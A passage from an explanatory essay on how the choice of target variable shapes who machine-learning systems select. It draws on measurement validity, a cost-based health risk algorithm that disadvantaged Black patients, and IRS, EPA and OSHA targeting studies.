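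Errors in the labels do not always matter. Write Y = H + e, where H is the construct on the same scale as the label and e is the error. Because training pushes a model towards the average label for each kind of case, the model learns

E[Y | X = x] = E[H | X = x] + E[e | X = x]

If the errors average zero for every kind of case, the last term disappears, and the model can learn the construct from noisy labels, though it will need more of them. If the average error is the same for every kind of case, all the scores are off by the same amount, but the ranking is still right. If the average error varies from one kind of case to another, the model learns that variation as if it were part of the construct, and more data only makes it learn the variation more precisely.

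A proxy can introduce such errors by partly measuring something else. One data scientist in *Measurement as Bricolage* considered using length of hospital stay to measure how sick patients are, but pointed out that twelve hours in an emergency department may reflect short staffing or crowding. A proxy can also omit part of the construct, as income omits wealth, or measure the construct differently in different groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A model trained on these heights would exaggerate the difference in height between men and women even if it predicted the stated heights perfectly.

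### Seven kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach gathered tests for such failures from political science, education and psychology. They begin with reliability, whether a measure gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Many American school districts use value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely improve that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something other than teaching.

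A reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds two kilos. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista, as a measure of status should |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and leave out crimes that led to no arrest |
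| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it follow some other construct too closely? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be picking up gender itself |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Measurements of height should help to predict weight |
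| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes are an exception, which suggests that income is missing something |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | School districts used value-added scores in decisions about jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test |

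A test of predictive validity compares the scores with something outside the labels, unlike an accuracy test. Agreement with other tools can be misleading as evidence of convergent validity. For example, COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that predict arrests, but this agreement would not be evidence that any of them measures crime.

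Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and set no threshold for it. A developer has to support a claim of validity with evidence and argument, so two careful people could apply all seven tests and still disagree about whether a proxy is good enough. The tests are most useful for helping a developer decide what to check. In American health care, for example, the industry judged its algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and the problem became obvious once researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

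### The algorithm that ranked patients by cost

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complex health problems attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. This should prevent complications and emergency visits. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems rely on commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in Science in October 2019, examined one of the largest of these tools.

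The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

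The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Its target variable was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Its scores were roughly calibrated across the two groups at every level, meaning that patients with the same score had about the same average cost regardless of race. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

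It was not true for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed a similar gap. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier studies suggest that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality. If R is the score, C is cost, H is the number of chronic conditions, and B and W stand for Black and White patients, the two findings are

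E[C | R, B] ≈ E[C | R, W], but E[H | R, B] > E[H | R, W]

Both can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a doctor because of transport, work or child care, even with insurance. Some doctors may discriminate, and Black patients have less trust in the health care system.

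Suppose insurers spend $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient but $1,500 on each condition of a Black patient. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four will both cost $6,000, so a perfect predictor of cost must give them the same score. Leaving race out of the features does not solve this, because last year's bills already reflect the lower spending.

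### Who would get the extra help

To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Even the original 17.7% was higher than Black patients' 11.9% share of the records, so comparing only selection rates would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. One has to account for illness to see the bias against them.

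The 46.5% is a benchmark, not a forecast of what a better target would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illness in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no model can know in advance. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three models themselves, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

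| Target variable | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The patients the chronic-conditions model selected accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those the total-cost model selected, but the share who were Black was nearly twice as high. A developer who looked only at predictive performance would have seen little reason to worry about the choice of target, even though it determined who would get help.

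Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the same number of patients by worst predicted health.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients from across the country. Black patients in this dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined health with cost, and kept the same patients, features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

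### Whether cost was the wrong target

The algorithm was part of Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

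This is true, and for some purposes it is useful. A health system that bears the financial risk of its patients' care needs to know how much that care will cost. If it spends less on Black patients, an accurate budget has to reflect that, however unjust the reason. A model that predicted illness would give it a worse budget. Cost was therefore a suitable target for forecasting spending but not for finding the patients in greatest need. Nobody could have found this fault by studying the model alone, because it depended on how the predictions were used.

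Total cost was a questionable target even for saving money, which was one of the programme's aims. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this aim made the manufacturer's choice reasonable, but they point out that care management does not reduce all costs. It mainly prevents crises that lead to emergency and hospital care, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. To save money, a programme should therefore select patients by their avoidable costs. The model that predicted avoidable costs selected a group that was 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the model that predicted total costs.

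Buyers may not realise what a score predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical reviewer who asks a hospital team which variable its "risk engine" predicts. The team's leader, confused by the question, answers that it predicts risk. The reviewer has to read the developer's promotional materials to learn that it predicts cost. The playbook distinguishes an algorithm's actual target, which is what it predicts, from its ideal target, which is what it should predict to help with the decision. The playbook calls the error that arises when the two differ "label choice bias".

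Commentators disagree about whether ordinary tests of validity would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed them as a reliable measure of how much care people use, and that it fails on ethical grounds. Jacobs and Wallach regard the case as a failure of predictive validity, because Black and White patients with equal scores were not equally healthy. Their account is more convincing, since the hospital wanted to measure need and not use. But someone would have had to run the test separately for Black and White patients, because cost and illness are highly correlated across all patients and a single correlation would have hidden the problem.

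The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild and severe conditions equally, and it depends on diagnosis, which usually requires seeing a doctor. If some Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed because of poor access to care, the study may understate the gap. The measure also doesn't show who would benefit from the programme. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, but the study did not test this.

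### What has changed since 2019

The study has had a clearer effect on how people test these algorithms than on the algorithms themselves. Companies have disclosed little about their products. Eight of the top American health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019). Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells risk scores, tested its own models using the study's definition of bias. It is sensible for vendors to test their own products, but these tests are weaker evidence than an independent audit.

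The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* draws on work with dozens of organisations, including health care providers, insurers and regulators. It reports that wrong targets are a far more common cause of bias than poor accuracy at predicting the right target. The pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and is less accurate for Black patients, is an example of poor accuracy. In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, the researchers add that biased proxies caused nearly all the bias they found in other algorithms. The organisations were not a random sample, so the finding cannot show how many algorithms have the problem, but it suggests that Impact Pro was not an isolated case.

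New York's financial regulator has since told insurers to test their use of AI and consumer data for unfair discrimination, and to look for a less biased alternative if a system disadvantages a demographic group. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that the guidance also holds insurers responsible for tools they get from other companies. The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, but not the selection of patients for extra care.

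### How data scientists choose a target

Impact Pro's developers followed common practice. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies also used predicted cost to find patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of health needs, available in many datasets without cleaning.

Convenience often influences the choice of outcome. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Luke Guerdan, Devansh Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care, about their past projects and a hypothetical one. The data scientists started with data that already existed and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, whereas the traditional approach is to define a construct first and then collect data to measure it. The paper calls this practice "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term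 for making do with whatever materials are at hand.

They judged targets by five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target would require, and portability, which is whether other institutions could use the same definition. Some were much stricter about performance than about validity, especially if the stakes seemed low or better data would be expensive. One used a minimum AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to proceed with a project. Guerdan and colleagues think performance was treated more strictly because it can be expressed as a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

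When a target fell short, the data scientists used five strategies to improve it. One was "swapping", which both the car-finance team and a health researcher in the interviews used. The researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with cardiovascular disease, which was hard to predict. Switching to kidney disease helped, partly because some of the model's features were closely related to the definition of the new outcome. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said it would be a greater concern in a clinic.

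"Piggybacking" means borrowing a formulation from earlier work. One data scientist at a company that marked school essays on a six-point scale adopted the field's most prominent performance measure. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave a six. Some students submitted an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score, and the company had to change the measure. The widespread use of cost in care management looks like a similar habit on a much larger scale.

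"Composing" combines several outcomes. To measure students' work ethic, one data scientist predicted their grades from their standardised test scores and treated lower grades than expected as a sign of poor work ethic. There is some evidence that this measure is valid, since students in an introductory class who scored poorly on it were more willing to copy homework, and it also correlated with who later stayed and graduated. But "work ethic" may be too strong a name, because a job or an illness can also lower a student's grades.

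"Refining" makes smaller changes to a definition. One data scientist and a vet defined animal diseases by checking clinical notes for cases that their current rules got wrong. They went through 20 to 30 rounds for a disease and accepted that up to about a tenth of the labels would still be wrong.

"Bridging" uses a convenient proxy but checks it against a better measure where one exists. A company that ran an online mathematics platform wanted to know whether changes to its content helped weak readers, but it had test scores from only a few schools. Its data scientist estimated reading ability from students' performance in an early lesson and compared the estimates with the available scores. Bridging is the most defensible of the five strategies because it tests the proxy against something closer to the construct. A hospital that uses cost as a proxy could compare it with laboratory results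 for some of its patients.

These accounts come from people in the researchers' professional networks describing their own work, so they cannot show how often each strategy is used or how well it works. They do show that experienced practitioners think about validity, even if they don't use the term. One abandoned a model that accurately predicted test results for coeliac disease. The clinic wanted to use the model on everyone, but the patients with test results already looked ill to their doctors, a problem that the model's accuracy did not reveal.

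### When software makes it easy to try new targets

Automated tools can quickly train and test a model on a new target. In principle, this lets people consider more targets and choose a better one. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested this with 48 students who had some training in machine learning.

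The participants used data from a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, they had to choose a target that captured whether the pandemic had harmed a student's mental health, and in the other, whether it had harmed the student's academic performance. Each task offered ten yes-or-no variables, and participants could use one or join two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. The software trained a model for each target they tried and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it identified.

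The software had four versions. The basic one made no recommendations. Another ranked targets by their relevance to the goal, and another by the model's sensitivity. The last put the best trade-offs first, meaning targets that no other target beat on both measures. Each participant did the two tasks with different versions, so 24 people used each version.

People who used the basic version or the sensitivity ranking chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. With the basic version, they typically started with relevant targets, then drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". Participants did not seem to notice it, since they described their final choices as "moderately relevant" whichever version they used. Both versions that showed a relevance score reduced the drift. People who saw targets ranked by both measures took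 an average of 286 seconds, compared with 402 for the basic version, although this difference may be due to chance.

The researchers designed the experiment to make relevance and sensitivity conflict, and professionals who know their field better might resist the temptation better than students did. The relevance score came from a language model that compared the wording of the target with that of the goal. The score agreed with human judgements about as well as people agreed with one another, and the main result held when the researchers used the participants' own judgements of relevance instead. But a score like this would probably not have exposed the problem with Impact Pro, because "future health care costs" is close in meaning to "future health care needs", and the wording doesn't show that some patients receive less care than others.

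### Comparing candidate targets

Fast training is more useful for comparing which people different targets would select. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends starting with the decision and stating the ideal target before looking at the data. For a care management programme, this might be "patients whose health is likely to get worse over the next year". The developer can then list the recorded quantities that might stand in for it, such as total costs, avoidable costs, chronic conditions and laboratory results. For each one, the developer should ask what else it measures, what it leaves out and whether it leaves out more for some groups than for others.

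The next step is to train a model on each candidate outcome, using the same cases, features and method, and compare whom each would select for the same number of places. These lists are directly comparable, whereas accuracy figures are a poor guide because an error of $1,000 is neither larger nor smaller than an error of one chronic condition. If the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had 1,000 places, a model trained on total costs would select about 141 Black patients and a model trained on chronic conditions about 267, so at least 126 places would go to different people.

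A hospital may not need its full dataset to make a first comparison of candidate targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same three targets and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and equal to 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one.

The developer should then examine the people whom only one model selects, using evidence that neither model was trained to predict. In the hospital's case, clinicians could review a sample of these patients' records without knowing which model selected each patient. If many of the patients selected only by the cost model are stable and receive expensive routine treatment, cost is a poor target for the programme. If many of those selected only by the chronic-conditions model have several mild illnesses, the count should give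 more weight to severe ones. The developer should repeat the comparison for each group that might have less access to care, to find people who were wrongly left out.

This comparison can miss a flaw that all the candidates share. Costs, diagnoses and laboratory results depend on a patient seeing a doctor, so models that predict them may all overlook people who rarely do. To find those people, the hospital would need information from elsewhere, such as a survey or health checks for a random sample of its members. If no available target is close enough to the ideal one, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* advises the organisation to consider collecting new data, and to suspend the algorithm if it cannot be fixed.

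## Aiming audits and inspections at rates, amounts or effects

A tax authority can examine only a small share of the returns it receives, and a safety regulator can visit only a small share of workplaces. Each can decide where to look by ranking cases by the chance of a violation, the expected size of the violation, or the expected effect of an inspection. These rankings often select different cases, even though each could be described as a way to find the worst offenders.

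### Two tax returns and one audit

Suppose a tax authority has time to audit one of two returns.

| Return | Chance of an error | Size of the error, if there is one | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 90% | $500 | $450 |
| David | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 |

A model trained on yes-or-no labels, which record whether past audits found an error, will rank Clara first. A model trained on the dollar amounts will rank David first. Researchers call the yes-or-no task classification and the task of predicting an amount regression. If A is the amount of tax missing from a return, and correct returns count as zero, then

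E[A | X] = P[A > 0 | X] × E[A | A > 0, X]

The classifier estimates only the probability, so a $500 error counts the same as a $20,000 one.

A hundred audits of returns like Clara's would find 90 errors worth $45,000 in total. A hundred audits of returns like David's would find 20 errors worth $400,000, but would also put 80 people who had made no errors through an audit. Choosing between them means weighing the money against that burden, and the models' accuracy is irrelevant to that choice.

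The effect of an inspection is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected harm without an inspection minus the expected harm with one. For taxes, the amount an audit finds is a reasonable first estimate of this effect, because most of that money would otherwise stay unpaid, though it leaves out any change in how people file in later years. The amount of harm at a factory is a much less obvious guide to the effect of inspecting it, because inspecting a dangerous factory prevents only some of the injuries that would have happened there.

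### Predicting errors or predicting dollars

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, has used classification models to help choose returns for audit since the 1970s. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) examined what would happen if the IRS predicted the amount of unreported tax instead. They worked with the Treasury Department and had records of about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS had chosen the returns for these audits by stratified random sampling and checked them line by line to learn how much tax people in general fail to report. Ordinary audits could not have shown this, because they cover returns that already look suspicious.

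The researchers counted a return as containing an error if it understated the tax by more than $200. They trained their models on three-quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest scores, matching the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million audits. They used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method, to approximate the IRS's traditional approach. The random forest is a more flexible method that combines many decision trees.

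| Model | What it predicts | Unreported tax found per year | Audits that find no significant error | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether there is an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether there is an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | The amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
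| Perfect knowledge | The amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The random forest classifier was much better than the simple one at finding returns with errors, but it found half as much money. It selected lower-middle and middle earners almost exclusively, and nobody from the highest-earning fifth. Yet in the random audits, both the share of returns with errors and the average size of the errors were highest among the top tenth of earners. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high earners' returns are harder to predict. A classifier that can choose fewer than one return in a hundred selects those that are almost certain to have errors, like Clara's. When the same method predicted amounts instead, the audit rate rose with income across almost the whole income range, much as it would with perfect knowledge.

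The researchers also tried to correct the classifier without changing what it predicted. When they required that people who had underreported face the same chance of audit at every income, the tax found fell to $0.69 billion. Requiring only that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced the tax found by much less, about $50 million, but the total was still less than a third of what the regression model found. Changing the target did more for both revenue and the distribution of audits than adding fairness rules to a model with the wrong target.

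The regression model's drawback is that it would lead to more fruitless audits, about 262,000 out of 1.1 million a year, compared with about 39,000 for the random forest classifier. The extra revenue comes to roughly $32,000 per extra fruitless audit. Many governments would accept that trade, though the figure leaves out the time, fees and worry that an audit imposes on the taxpayer. The simulations also can't show exactly what the IRS would gain, because its models are confidential and even its random audits miss some evasion by top earners.

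### Which dollars to count

Even when a model predicts an amount, its designers must choose which amount. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports low- and middle-income workers, especially those with children. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference. Claimants can underreport tax in two main ways, by overclaiming credits, for example for a child who lives elsewhere, or by hiding income. The IRS's main system for auditing claimants, the Dependent Database, looks for overclaimed credits.

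Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2024) studied how this focus affects Black taxpayers. They used about 148 million returns for 2014, 780,000 ordinary audits, and the same random audits as Black and colleagues. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood, and checked the estimates against North Carolina voter records, in which many people state their race.

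Using these probabilities, the researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Most of it came from a difference in audit rates between Black claimants and other claimants. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of the audits concerning the credit, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. The disparity remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

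To find out why, they trained two random forest models on random audits of EITC claimants. One predicted a claimant's total underreported tax. The other predicted only the part due to overclaimed refundable credits. Each selected 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate.

| How claimants are selected | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
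| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The model that predicted credit overclaims came close to reproducing the IRS's disparity, and the one that predicted total underreporting reversed it. Their audit success rates would have been almost the same, since about 89% of the returns the first model selected contained some underreporting, compared with 90% for the second. But the average amount underreported was $5,952 for the first model and $10,164 for the second.

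The reversal happens because different groups tend to make the two kinds of error. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014), but hidden income has no such limit. The largest sums therefore come from people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black. Errors about children are more common among Black claimants, affecting an estimated 27% of their returns compared with 16% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point to lower marriage rates combined with rules that stop people claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help to support.

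The choice of target caused only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and by how much, selecting the largest overclaims would still produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points between Black and other claimants, compared with the actual gap of 1.96. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's identity is missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

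### Why a tax agency might still prefer small errors

In the working-paper version of the study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) named three choices that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers: minimising the share of audits that find nothing, targeting refundable credits, and limiting the number of complex returns audited. An agency could have a sensible reason for each.

Complex returns cost more to audit. Among EITC claimants, an audit costs the IRS an average of $369.70 if the return has substantial business income and $23.09 if it does not, mainly because the IRS can handle simple cases by post. If Clara's audit costs the lower amount and David's the higher, auditing Clara would find about $19 per dollar spent, and auditing David about $11. David's return is still the better choice if the agency can do only one more audit. But if its limit is money, it should start with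 people like Clara, even though the predicted amount for David is larger.

Black and colleagues found the same reversal when they replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent in a typical year. When they selected returns by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost, nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes, and the audits found $21.1 billion. When they started with the largest predicted amounts and continued until the money ran out, the audits found only $2.2 billion. This result is the best financial case for the IRS's practice, but the simulation probably overstates how much cheap audits find. It took the amounts from the thorough random audits and the costs from ordinary ones, and a $23 exchange of letters is unlikely to uncover everything that a line-by-line examination does.

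The low cost also results partly from policy. If a taxpayer does not answer the letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim and closes the case. Black and colleagues cite research on EITC audits by mail in which up to 75% of cases were decided against the taxpayer because the taxpayer did not reply, replied inadequately or could not be reached by mail. Some of these people were probably entitled to the credit.

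The same practice distorts the IRS's main measure of success, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. A low rate should mean the agency is leaving honest taxpayers alone. This matters to people on low incomes, because an audit can delay a refund they need for rent or car repairs. But GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the congressional watchdog, reports that the IRS counts unanswered letters as "changes". The division responsible uses past results to plan new audits, so it may direct them towards people who tend not to reply instead of people who owe tax. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The label "change" is a proxy for an error, and it is least reliable for people who move often or have trouble getting help with the paperwork.

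The focus on credits also has a political history. In 1997, Congress and the Clinton administration agreed to protect the EITC's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement, and official estimates of improper EITC payments are still around 25%. A government may reasonably care more about money it wrongly pays out than about an equal sum it fails to collect, particularly if it can stop the payment in time. Elzayn and colleagues did not subtract successful appeals or debts that the IRS never collects, so their simulations somewhat overstate the revenue from finding hidden business income. They note, however, that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting.

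They estimate that switching to total underreporting would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and increase the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold. The additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would have to conduct fewer audits with its existing staff.

### What the IRS changed

The IRS quickly accepted the main finding. In a May 2023 letter, then IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's own early work supported it, and that the IRS was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It expected this to reduce the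 disparity and increase the return on each audit.

EITC claimants who file early in the season differ from those who file late, and the IRS used to select a fixed number of cases from this changing pool. An advisory subcommittee's letter to the Treasury Department (2024) reports that the agency now also adjusts its selection as returns arrive, to pick the most productive cases.

In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the IRS had significantly reduced audits of the credit, introduced a new scoring model and planned two trials of machine learning. One would test a model against the Dependent Database at finding all kinds of error in credit claims. The other model, which the IRS began testing in August 2024, selects claimants by the business expenses they report. The IRS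 is using it to explore the finding that auditing larger and more complex cases would bring in more money with less disparity.

Neither trial had produced results when TIGTA reported in May 2025, and the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Managers said their aim was to select taxpayers solely by their risk of noncompliance. That risk could mean the chance of any error, the expected overclaim or the expected total, and the IRS would select very different people depending on which one it targeted. After GAO's review, the IRS said it would calculate the no-change rate with and without unanswered letters, and that it had begun to consider the revenue that audits protect alongside that rate.

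Targeting large amounts requires experienced auditors, but thousands of auditors and other staff left the IRS in the 2025 fiscal year. Revenue from audits fell by $3.5 billion that year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. An agency with fewer auditors will find cheap postal audits more attractive, regardless of its models' output. The IRS also uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not assessed the risks of some of them, according to a report described in Cohn's (2026) *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

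### Frequent violations and large discharges

Environmental regulators also face the choice between rates and amounts, but their inspections protect the people who live nearby as well. The Clean Water Act limits what American facilities may discharge into rivers and lakes, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states oversee more than 300,000 such facilities. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) predicted each facility's chance of failing an inspection from its characteristics and past violations. Inspecting the facilities with the highest predicted chance of failing could detect over seven times as many violations as existing practice.

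No regulator could adopt that plan as it stands. A facility that knows its low score means it will never be inspected has less reason to obey the law, and inspectors in one state can't simply move to another. Hino and colleagues also proposed allocations that accounted for gaming and institutional limits. SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance* gives a lower figure for the study, a doubling of detected violations without additional inspections. Even that would be a large improvement, but only in the number of violations detected, which counts minor and serious ones alike.

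Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, built models to support an EPA initiative that aimed to lower the rate of serious violations. They compared this aim with targeting the amount of pollution that facilities discharge above their permitted limits. A small treatment plant that exceeds its limit slightly in most months adds more to the rate than a large one that exceeds its limit enormously once a year. Targeting the rate would therefore shift attention towards smaller facilities in rural, mostly White areas and away from the most severe violators, which are more often in densely populated minority communities (Stanford News, 2021).

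In the tax studies, moving from the rate of errors to the total amount shifted audits away from people on lower incomes and, among EITC claimants, away from Black taxpayers. In this case, moving from rates to amounts would bring more inspections to minority communities. The two shifts have similar merits because an audit burdens the person audited, whereas inspecting a polluting plant benefits its neighbours. An agency therefore needs to know whether an inspection burdens or benefits a group before it can judge a change of target by whether that group receives more or fewer inspections.

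The choice of which facilities to score mattered as much as the choice of target. The EPA initiative initially left out facilities with general permits, which cover many similar facilities under one set of terms. This excluded about 40% of wastewater treatment facilities. States use different rules to decide which facilities receive these permits, so the initiative could include one plant and exclude an identical one across a state border. Benami and colleagues found that these arbitrary differences shifted protection away from areas with larger minority populations. A more accurate model could not correct this, because the excluded facilities never received a score.

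Harm depends on the pollutant, the size of the river and how people use the water, so the large discharges are not necessarily the most harmful. Excess discharge is closer to the purpose of the law than a count of violations, but it is still a proxy. Elinor Benami told Stanford News that turning the initiative into steps for a computer "forced a conversation about making implicit decisions explicit".

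### Injuries that an inspection would prevent

The tax and water studies measured what inspectors would find, whereas *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated the effect of inspections on workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law, had randomly assigned some of the inspections in a programme for dangerous workplaces. The researchers could therefore compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that had avoided inspection only by chance.

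Without random assignment, the comparison could easily have been misleading. Injuries often fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, because such a year is partly bad luck. If a regulator inspects workplaces after bad years, comparing their injuries before and after will therefore tend to overstate the effect of inspection. Comparing inspected workplaces with all others would tend to understate it, since the inspected ones were more dangerous to begin with.

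On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. This implies that a typical workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries in that period without an inspection. The researchers then used machine learning to simulate other ways of choosing workplaces to inspect, and compared how many injuries each would have averted.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Serious injuries averted over five years |
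|---|---|
| OSHA's actual rule | 2.4 per inspection on average |
| Highest predicted number of injuries | Nearly as many as under the effect rule |
| Highest estimated effect of an inspection | Up to twice as many as under the actual rule |

If each inspection had the average effect, 1,000 inspections under OSHA's actual rule would avert about 2,400 serious injuries. Choosing workplaces by estimated effect could have averted up to 4,800, and choosing them by predicted injuries almost as many. OSHA could therefore have gained much from better predictions, but little more from predicting effects instead of injuries.

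A likely explanation is that inspections reduce injuries by a similar proportion in most workplaces. If the proportion is r, then Y(1) = (1 − r)Y(0), and

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] = r × E[Y(0) | X]

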